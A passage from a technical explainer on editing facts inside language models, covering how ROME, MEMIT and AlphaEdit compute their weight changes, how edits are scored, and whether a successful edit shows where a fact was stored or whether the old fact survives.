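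C describes which directions the existing keys use most, and C⁻¹ reduces the change along them. Nobody has a list of all the keys a layer handles, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produced from Wikipedia text. The overall scale of C doesn't affect the edit, because doubling C halves C⁻¹k\* and doubles Λ.

The formula also predicts the side effects. For any other key k, the layer's output moves by

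(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for k\*. Any other key that overlaps with k\*, as measured through C⁻¹, also gets a share of the correction, whether or not this is intended.

### An edit small enough to do by hand

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that C and W are both the 2×2 identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The edit should make W return v\* = (0, 2) for the key k\* = (1, 1).

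- The gap is v\* − Wk\* = (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1).
- C⁻¹k\* is (1, 1), and its dot product with k\* is 2.
- Λ is therefore (−0.5, 0.5).

Writing matrices row by row, the change and the edited matrix are

Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ = [[−0.5, −0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

W′ = [[0.5, −0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]

The edited key, (1, 1), now returns (0, 2), as required. The key (1, −1) still returns itself because it is at right angles to (1, 1). But (1, 0), which also used to return itself, now returns (0.5, 0.5) because it overlaps with the edited key and receives half of the correction. If (1, 1) is the key for Paris and (1, 0) is the key for Marseille, editing the value for Paris has also changed the value for Marseille.

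C can reduce this damage. If keys along (1, 0) are much more common, C might be [[9, 0], [0, 1]]. The same steps then give a change of [[−0.1, −0.9], [0.1, 0.9]]. The edited key still returns exactly (0, 2), but (1, 0) moves only to (0.9, 0.1). The rarer key (0, 1) changes more and now returns (−0.9, 1.9).

### How researchers score an edit

Three scores measure whether an edit worked. All three use prompts from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME.

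- The **rewrite score**, or efficacy, tests the prompt that the editor used, such as "Paris is in the country of".
- The **paraphrase score**, or generalisation, tests the same fact in other words.
- The **neighbourhood score**, or specificity, tests similar subjects that shared the old answer. Marseille is also in France, and should stay there.

Meng and colleagues counted a rewrite or paraphrase as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, and a neighbour as successful if the old answer was still more probable. This standard is easy to meet because it compares only those two answers. If "France" falls from 60% to 2% and "Italy" rises from 0.1% to 3%, the edit counts as a success, although the model will almost always give an answer other than "Italy".

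Hase and colleagues used versions that measure how far the probabilities moved. Let p and p′ be the probability of the new answer before and after the edit. Then

rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

The paraphrase score uses the same formula on the reworded prompts. In the example above, the rewrite score is only about 0.03. For a neighbour, any movement is bad, so

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

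If the probability of "Italy" for Marseille rises from 1% to 10%, this score is about 0.91.

In the original evaluation, which made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0% on rewrites, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbours, compared with 78.1% on neighbours for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100.0% on rewrites, but only 40.4% on neighbours. Using the scores together can therefore distinguish a specific edit from one that also disrupts neighbouring facts, but it misses some failures, including some that bear on whether the old fact survives.

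### From one fact to thousands

ROME makes one edit at a time, and the side effects add up. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that ROME worked well on GPT-J for up to 10 edits to the same model but began to deteriorate at 32. Their replacement, MEMIT, calculates a batch of edits together and spreads them over several layers. For GPT-J, they used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8.

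For each fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a change δ to the residual stream at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in turn so that together they produce δ. Layer 3 supplies one sixth of δ, layer 4 supplies one fifth of what is still missing, and so on, until layer 8 supplies everything that remains. MEMIT measures the remainder again after each layer, because editing one layer changes what reaches the next. If every step worked perfectly, each layer would contribute one sixth of δ.

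Within a layer, let the columns of K₁ be the keys of all the facts to edit, and let R hold the corresponding gaps between the outputs the editor wants and the current ones. The change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is again an estimate of how the layer's existing keys are distributed, multiplied by a number that sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective, which is to preserve old outputs while memorising new ones. ROME requires the edited key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts some error there to disturb other outputs less. In the 2×2 example, with C₀ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT's change would be [[−⅓, −⅓], [⅓, ⅓]]. The edited key would then return (⅓, 1⅔), two thirds of the way to the target (0, 2).

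After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on rewrites and 88.6% on paraphrases. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on both measures and on a third that tests neighbouring subjects. A model that had lost all relevant information would also give the new answer a higher probability than the old one about half the time, for both edited subjects and their neighbours, so ROME's score doesn't show that half its edits worked.

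MEMIT is less reliable when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time. The neighbourhood score declined steadily with both MEMIT and ROME, although ROME lost almost three times as many of its own earlier edits as MEMIT did. In the toy matrix, each edit shifts the output for every overlapping key, including those of earlier edits.

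### Keeping the change away from protected keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this interference instead of balancing it against the edit. Let K₀ hold the keys whose outputs should stay the same. AlphaEdit builds a projection matrix P that removes every direction these keys use, so PK₀ = 0. If the editor multiplies any proposed change Δ by P before adding it, then

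(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The protected keys return exactly what they returned before, however large Δ is.

In the 2×2 example, suppose that the editor protects (1, 0). P is then [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which deletes the first number of any key, and the projected key Pk\* is (0, 1). The smallest permitted change that sends (1, 1) to (0, 2) is

[[0, −1], [0, 1]]

The edited key returns (0, 2), and (1, 0) now returns (1, 0) exactly. Meeting both conditions means that the key (1, −1), which ROME left alone, must now return (2, −2). ROME's formula approaches this same edit as keys along (1, 0) become more common in C, because it gives more weight to preserving the outputs of common keys, whereas AlphaEdit requires the outputs of keys along (1, 0) to stay the same.

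The full method is less strict than the toy case. It adds a penalty on large changes, which in this example would halve the edit, so that (1, 1) returned (0.5, 1.5). Another penalty discourages changes that affect keys from earlier edits. The 100,000 keys from Wikipedia facts use nearly every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the keys use it very little, meaning that its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01. With an exact projection, the editor could not change the output for any key in the protected set, so it could not edit those facts.

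After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on rewrites and 94.2% on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65% on each. With AlphaEdit, the neighbourhood score still fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%. The proof only covers keys that P removes completely, so this drop doesn't contradict it. But the drop shows that the guarantee, as Fang and colleagues implemented it, doesn't extend to everything an editor would want to preserve.

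### What the AlphaEdit reproduction confirmed

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit with the original code on the original three models (Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J). They reproduced the core result at 2,000 CounterFact edits, with rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores all within about one percentage point of the published ones.

Suresh and Hariharan measured lower text quality than Fang and colleagues had reported. Fluency, which falls when a model repeats itself, was 8–15% lower. Consistency, which compares generated text with reference articles about subjects that share the new answer, was lower by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. Part of the problem seems to be in the code that generates the text, because the unedited Llama 3 scored just as badly as the edited one. When Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code, the unedited models'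 consistency moved closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. They could not establish whether another fault remained or whether AlphaEdit damages a model's writing in a way that the three main scores do not measure.

They also tried the method on newer models. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with a rewrite score of 99.8%, and on two small Llama 3.2 models. It failed on Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3 3.8B, where rewrite scores stayed below 50%. For Gemma-2, they suggest that an extra normalisation step rescales the MLP output after the edited matrix, so the edit no longer changes the output by the calculated amount. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because, even before editing, Phi-3 ranked the false answer above the true one in 46% of cases, against 8–22% for the original three models. The test may therefore not have measured Phi-3's knowledge properly.

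Longer sequences of edits gave a stranger result. The table lists the GPT-J scores. Small differences between rows mean little because the test sets differ slightly.

| Edits to GPT-J | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| ROME, one | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| ROME, 10,000 in a row | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
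| AlphaEdit, 2,000 (Fang and colleagues) | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 (reproduction) | 99.8% | 96.1% | 75.7% |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 (reproduction) | 48.3% | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 (reproduction) | 97.8% | 89.7% | 62.2% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models in this test scored close to 50% on every measure, which again suggests they had no useful preference between the two answers. The edits may have used up the free directions, but that would not easily explain why GPT-J almost fully recovered by 10,000 edits and Llama 3 8B partly recovered, while GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B stayed near 50%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Until someone resolves this, the 5,000-edit result is a good reason not to rely on AlphaEdit's protection at that scale, but it is not a precise estimate of where that protection fails.

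Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

### No step looks for the old answer

None of these methods checks whether the edited matrix stored the old answer. All three subtract the layer's current output, which is Wk\* in ROME, from the desired output. The edit replaces whatever the current output contributed to "France", but the formula works just as well if it contributed nothing. The search for v\* doesn't target the old answer either. "France" matters only because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the other answers lose some when "Italy" gains.

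Suppose the model scores two answers, France and Italy, and gives the one with the higher score. When the subject is Paris, an attention layer adds (3, 0) to the scores and the MLP layer chosen for editing adds (0, 0), so the model answers "France" entirely because of attention. The search for v\* might find that an MLP output of (0, 5) makes the model answer "Italy", and ROME will insert that output exactly. The total is now (3, 5), so the model answers "Italy", although the attention layer still adds 3 to France's score and the edited matrix never held the old fact. If the MLP layer had supplied the (3, 0) instead, and attention nothing, the same v\* would have erased France's score. The rewrite score would count both edits as successes.

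Causal tracing is the only step meant to find where the model recalls the fact, and the formula doesn't depend on that step. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's moral judgements about actions, but skipped tracing and edited the layer that a standard software library sets by default.

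## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

ROME edits usually work, and Meng and colleagues chose where to make them by tracing where the model recalls facts. It is tempting to treat the success of the edit as confirmation of the location. The argument runs as follows:

1. Causal tracing finds a site, such as the middle MLP layers at the last token of "Paris", where restoring activations brings the right answer back.
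2. Editing the weights at that site changes the answer.
3. Those weights therefore stored the fact.

Arguments of this kind are common. Hase and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies that check a localisation by editing the neurons, weights or directions identified.

The conclusion that the edited layer stored the fact needs two more premises. The first is that if a layer's activations carry a fact, that layer's weights supplied it. This isn't guaranteed, because the layer may only be transforming what earlier layers supplied. The second is that the edit would have failed at a layer that did not store the fact. If edits work just as well at unrelated layers, success at one layer isn't evidence that the layer stored the fact.

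### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the 652 facts that the model already completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate.

The researchers traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and divided each indirect effect by the drop in probability that the noise had caused. This tracing effect is 0 if restoring the activations did nothing and 1 if it brought back all the original probability. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and repeated the edit separately at eight other layers between 1 and 28.

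ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J somewhere between layers 4 and 9, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked outside that range, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The edits still worked, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. If a successful edit showed that a layer had stored the fact, almost every layer would have stored almost every fact.

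Tracing also failed to predict which edits would work better. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from the layer they edited, from the tracing effect at that layer, and from both:

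| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" found that adding the tracing effect to the choice of edited layer explained 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in ROME's edit success. The results were much the same with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

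The researchers repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, to check whether facts are so spread out that every edit hits a layer that stores part of the fact. For each of these facts, at most three layers besides the peak had an effect at least half as large as the peak. Tracing still added only 0.2 points.

### Were the scores too high to compare?

One objection is that almost every edit scored close to 100%, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. A correlation of −0.13 among scores that average 99% could come from a few edits that fell short. The 94.7% is also less informative than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer but the last. Nearly all the variation must therefore come from the difference between layer 28 and the others. Hase and colleagues tuned each method to keep its rewrite score at or below 99%, but this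 still left little room for scores to differ.

Their other experiments address the objection better because the scores depended less on the layer. They defined four more editing tasks, each closer to causal tracing in some respect, and ran all five tasks with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table gives the range across the four methods.

| What the edit should do | Variation explained by the layer | Added by tracing |
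|---|---|---|
| Make a false answer more probable | 67.7–94.7% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Produce the answer the model gives when noise scrambles the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 0–1.5 points |
| Make the true answer less probable ("fact erasure") | 64.3–92.5% | 0–0.3 points |
| Make the true answer more probable | 38.3–90.5% | 0–1.1 points |
| Produce the true answer although noise has scrambled the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 0.3–3.2 points |

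On average, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, though much of the variation was left to explain. When ROME inserted false facts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in its paraphrase scores, and tracing added 2.4 points. Some of the remaining variation may be noise that no measurement could predict, but high scores can't be the whole reason that tracing predicted so little.

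Fact erasure is the most relevant task, since someone who wants to remove a fact should care most about where it is stored. Knowing the tracing effect helped by at most 0.3 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant with ROME and MEMIT. However, "erasure" here means lowering the probability of the true answer, which an edit could do by suppressing the fact without removing it. The result therefore shows that tracing is a poor guide to where to suppress a fact, but not whether tracing would help someone make the fact unrecoverable.

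Tracing results predicted edit success best when the edit had to make the model produce the true answer from a subject scrambled with noise. This task is the most like tracing itself, and Hase and colleagues conclude that the noise caused the stronger relationship. Even on this task, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

The objection about high scores also does nothing to rescue the original argument, because the high scores are themselves the problem. Suppose we treat the rewrite scores as success rates, and assume that an edit succeeds 99% of the time at a layer that stored the fact and 96% of the time at a layer that did not. If we began by giving a layer a 30% chance of having stored the fact, then after a successful edit the chance should be

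(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.96) ≈ 0.31

The edit has raised our estimate by less than one percentage point.

Tracing can still be useful. Hase and colleagues argue that it identifies where activations carry information about a fact, while editing identifies where an intervention can change the answer. They also credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, which is where ROME works best. But nobody has independently established where GPT-J stores these 652 facts, so the mismatch alone can't show whether tracing located them correctly. The same uncertainty applies to the maps of factual recall that Du and colleagues compared before and after post-training, which also came from tracing.

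### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues summarise their explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so a large enough change at one layer may override what several earlier or later layers contribute. In their experiments, editing a single layer seemed to override information built up over five or ten other layers.

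They found this surprising because later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, and swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. One would therefore expect it to matter where new information enters the stream. They left the hypothesis for others to test.

The best layer to edit also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, using the probability the edited model assigned to text that the original model had written after a prompt such as "Paris is a". Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, while editing earlier layers tended to give better results on the usual measures. The choice of measure can't change where the model stored the fact before the edit.

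Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe another way for an intervention to succeed in the wrong place: it can activate a pathway that the model was not using. A small example shows how. Suppose that a layer outputs three numbers, (a, b, c), and the rest of the model calculates

answer = 2b + c

where 0 means France and 1 means Italy. For a French city the layer outputs (0, 0, 0), and for an Italian city it outputs (1, 0, 1). The model therefore relies on c. The number a also tracks the country, but nothing later in the model uses it. The number b would affect the answer, but it is always 0.

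If we copy the part of the Italian activation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) into the run for a French city, the activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the answer is 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, or Italy. The intervention used the difference in a, which has no effect, to switch on b, which the model never used. The number the model relies on, c, still has its French value. The changed answer could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the intervention found where the model represents the country.

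This is relevant to ROME because, for the prompt being edited, ROME's rank-one change to the weights has the same effect as adding a vector to the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues offer this link as an explanation of the mismatch between editing and localisation. Their result shows that a specific, well-behaved change in the answer can come from an unused pathway, but it doesn't show that every ROME edit relies on one.

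ROME also searches for the most effective output at its chosen layer, which makes success easier still. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested what happens when researchers search for the best possible edit at a location instead of trying a single plausible one. They studied truthfulness, which earlier work had associated with particular attention heads, and found that optimised edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as training the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. The experiment is only an analogy for ROME, because truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a single fact, and they changed activations rather than weights. Even so, anyone who claims that a site is special needs to compare it with equally well-optimised edits at other sites.

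Researchers often cite successful edits as evidence for "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons that supposedly store particular facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same editing methods to change grammatical behaviour, such as whether a noun follows "this" or "these". They argue that MLP weights store patterns in text that do not amount to knowledge, and that an account of factual recall must also include attention and the structure of the layers.

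This disagreement is partly about what "knowledge" means. A stored text pattern that reliably leads from Paris to France may still count as parametric knowledge. But the same editing methods also change grammar, so a successful edit can't establish that the edited neuron stored facts in particular. MLP layers could still store both facts and grammar.

### Several routes to the same answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how many layers Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a fact, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts that each model answered correctly.

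For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers first looked for the earliest layer after which the model no longer needed to process Merkel's name. They copied the vectors at her name from one layer into every later layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the earliest such layer was 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

They then looked for a minimal path, a set of layers that was enough to produce the answer but stopped being enough if they removed any layer. They passed Merkel's vectors through only the chosen layers and gave the skipped layers vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the right answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. The paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors as a step.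 A third of Llama's paths and 78.6% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer between their first and last steps.

Finally, they extended the search into deeper layers and found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, they could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

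Hochman and colleagues suggest that editing and localisation give different results because an edit works if it changes a step that the model's answer depends on, even if that step does not store the fact. For example, layer 3 might convert Merkel's vector into a form that layer 5 can use to look up her language. Changing that conversion could make the model answer "Italian", even though layer 5 stores the link between Merkel and German.

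For the same reason, a minimal path doesn't show where the fact is stored. Some of its layers may retrieve the fact, while others only prepare the input or convert the output. The search only required the alternative paths to differ, so two of them could share a layer that holds an essential part of the fact. Their depth also depended on the method. Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 13.9 on average when the researchers gave the skipped layers the vectors for Bill Gates, and at layer 17.7 when they used Merkel's own vectors.

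Hochman and colleagues add that a model may never use the alternative paths in a normal run, and that the paths could be leftovers from training. This matters for explaining how the model usually answers, but less for erasure, because a fact the model can produce through an unusual path is still recoverable. The search selected which layers to use but didn't supply the answer, so the association must come from the model's weights.

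### A single neuron for Barack Obama

Other recent evidence seems to favour precise localisation. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for individual MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. In the lookup-table picture, a neuron is one key together with its value. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and measured how strongly each neuron responded compared with its response to unrelated prompts. They ranked the neurons by

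stability = (average response)² / standard deviation of the response

so a neuron scored highly if it responded strongly whatever the prompt asked about Trump. They did this for 200 well-known names. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in one of the first six layers for 99% of the names.

They then tested whether these neurons affected the model's answers. Multiplying the activation of the Obama neuron by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but reduced the same measure for Trump only from 1.0 to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective effect.

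In the reverse test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated the neuron for the missing name. They used 109 questions for which the right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens when the name was present. The right answer was again in the top five for 63.3% of these questions when they activated the matching neuron, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for a different name.

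These results show where the model identifies the subject, not where it stores each fact about the subject. The Obama neuron responds to questions about both his origin and his location, and disabling it affects many facts at once. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points to factual circuits distributed across the model. The link between Obama and his wife's name could be in later layers and remain intact while the neuron is disabled. In that case, selective amnesia would result from a change in access to the fact rather than a change in the weights that store it.

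The amnesia test is also harsher than removing a neuron. Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 reverses its usual output and triples its strength, which could disrupt recall even if other neurons were enough to identify Obama. In the reverse test, the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each name, from values up to 200, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the success rate.

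Some names also shared a top neuron. Troy shared one with Helen of Troy, and Madrid shared another with the football club Atlético de Madrid. These neurons may respond partly to words within a name. But the top neuron for Paris also ranked first when the researchers wrote the city's name in other scripts, which is hard to explain if it detects only particular tokens.

The main limitation is that the strongest results come from one model. The table shows how many neurons passed the amnesia test in four other models, and how many of those could also restore knowledge about the missing name.

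| Model | Passed the amnesia test (of 200) | Also restored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The causal evidence was also weaker in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B. Hochman and colleagues found their redundant paths in Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, so differences between models might explain some of the apparent conflict. Both sets of findings can also be true of the same model. An early neuron can identify Obama, and several later layers can then retrieve a particular fact about him, with more than one combination of those layers able to do so.

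Yona and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version and found that the top neuron was the same for 190 of the 200 names. Instruction tuning therefore left this model's way of identifying well-known subjects almost unchanged. The names were mostly famous people, places and films, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to subjects that the model learns to avoid.

### Taking the weights apart

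Causal tracing, minimal paths and entity neurons all locate knowledge by changing activations and observing how the answer changes. *Parameter decomposition* addresses storage more directly, because it splits the weights into parts and tests which parts the model needs for a given input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

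W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes along one direction in its output, u. This has the same form as the single-matrix memory v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, although here v is the input direction. There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the researchers train the subcomponents to meet four conditions:

- Together with a leftover term, they add up to the original weights.
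- The model needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Removing the unneeded ones, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each one does as simple a job as possible.

The condition about removal is the hardest to meet. Suppose two subcomponents that seem unneeded add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 5. Random removals might miss the most damaging combinations, so during training the method searches for the removals that harm the output most. If even these do little harm, that is good evidence that the remaining subcomponents produce the output.

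Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into subcomponents, many of which had recognisable roles. In attention layers, a subcomponent typically spanned several heads. If these subcomponents are the model's real working parts, a fact may be spread across several heads rather than stored in one. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited by hand a part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

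Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the computation the method needs by decomposing only the parts of the weights that the model uses for chosen inputs. They targeted two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". A catch-all term holds the rest of each weight matrix. Training also includes ordinary text, because without it the subcomponents would reproduce the two completions but could take arbitrary values for other inputs, and removing them would do unpredictable damage.

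Researchers found 248 subcomponents in a model with 12 blocks and 85 million parameters outside its token embeddings. Some mattered only for "numpy", some only for "pandas", and others for both. Removing the subcomponents specific to one line suppressed that line's completion and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged.

They then exchanged the outputs of matching subcomponents. In simplified form, they replaced

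u_np v_numpyᵀ + u_pd v_pandasᵀ

with

u_pd v_numpyᵀ + u_np v_pandasᵀ

after adjusting the strengths. They did this with one pair in an attention layer and one pair in an MLP layer. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little effect on most other text.

This exchange is better evidence of storage than a successful ROME edit, which can work even if the matrix never held the old answer. Vigouroux and Sharkey reused output directions that they had already found in the model's weights, rather than searching for an output that would produce "pd". The exchange worked as predicted on the only two pairs they tried, which would be hard to explain if those subcomponents had nothing to do with the original associations.

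But the decomposition may still miss copies of a fact. If two mechanisms can each produce the answer, the pressure to use as few subcomponents as possible favours keeping one and moving the other into the catch-all term. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two separate ways, and the decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. A rough test found no sign of hidden copies for "numpy" and "pandas", but did find signs of them when they decomposed a model's ability to write CSS, a language for styling web pages. If facts have the redundant routes that Hochman and colleagues describe, someone could remove every subcomponent the method finds and still leave a working copy behind.

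The subcomponents also don't give a unique list of the places where a fact is stored. In the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents for the two Python lines, while the full decomposition used 1,708 for the same inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the targeted method merges subcomponents that always act together on the chosen inputs. They also warn that short memorised sequences are easy targets, and that removing knowledge about the world will probably take more work.

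The original method of Bushnaq and colleagues may not extend to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to single matrices from three pretrained models. To test whether the subcomponents had recognisable meanings, they showed a language model four passages that activated one subcomponent and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 37% of the time for subcomponents from GPT-2 small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen3-8B.

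Cao and colleagues propose an alternative that ties each subcomponent to a pattern in the model's activations. It scored 62% on Gemma and 57% on Qwen. Removing its subcomponents from the Qwen matrix was 6.7 times as specific to the intended activation pattern as removing random ones, while the original method did no better than random. This suggests that decomposition can find meaningful parts in a model of the size that people edit with AlphaEdit. However, the alternative uses activations to divide the weights, so it is less independent of methods such as tracing. The researchers also measured changes in activation patterns, not in facts. To test storage, someone would need to find the link between Paris and France in a model of this size with such a decomposition, remove it, and check whether the model can still produce the answer another way.

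## Does the old fact survive the edit?

ROME can make a model answer "Italy" by changing a layer that never stored "France", so a successful edit does not show whether the model has lost the old fact. The model may still store it and use it when someone asks in a different way.

### What replacing a fact would involve

An edit that changes Paris's country from France to Italy has replaced the old fact to the extent that the edited model behaves like a reference model that learned from the start that Paris is in Italy. Asked which country Paris is in, the reference model would answer "Italy" however the question was worded, and it would not complete "Paris is not in" with "Italy". It would leave Paris out of a list of cities in France, and it would infer that a letter posted at the Louvre needs Italian stamps. "France" would have no special influence on its answers.

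ROME's design makes two of these requirements hard to meet. Later words can't affect the activations at "Paris", so the edited layer makes the same correction there in "Paris is in" and "Paris is not in". Only later layers can account for the "not". A request for cities in France doesn't mention Paris, so the key for Paris probably won't appear until the model has already named Paris.

Models trained in the ordinary way can also fail reversed questions. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". It is therefore fair to expect an edited model to pass only the reversed questions that the reference model would pass.

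If "France" returns after an edit, there are three possible explanations, and more than one can be true:

- There is a *second copy*. Weights that the edit did not touch also link Paris to France, which is plausible given the evidence for redundant storage.
- The edit was an *incomplete overwrite*. The edited weights still carry the French link beneath a stronger Italian one, like the toy matrix that kept its French term at full strength.
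- It was a *narrow edit*. Some prompts produce a different key at "Paris", and the edited weights handle that key much as they did before.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on negated prompts. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. After 2,000 edits, they asked the model to complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct gave exactly the new answer, which is right for the first prompt and wrong for the second.

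| Test set | AlphaEdit, "is" | AlphaEdit, "is not" | MEMIT, "is" | MEMIT, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 77.5% | 6.2% |

After AlphaEdit edits with negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the model still gave the named answer (here, "English") to the positive prompt in 83.0% of CounterFact cases.

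Liu and colleagues propose that editing creates a shortcut from the subject ("Darrieux") to the new answer ("English"), and that the words in between contribute little. They compare this to adversarial attacks, which make small, meaningless changes to an input to force a chosen output. The hypothesis fits how ROME and its successors work. These methods take the key from the subject's last token and optimise the new value only to make "English" more probable.

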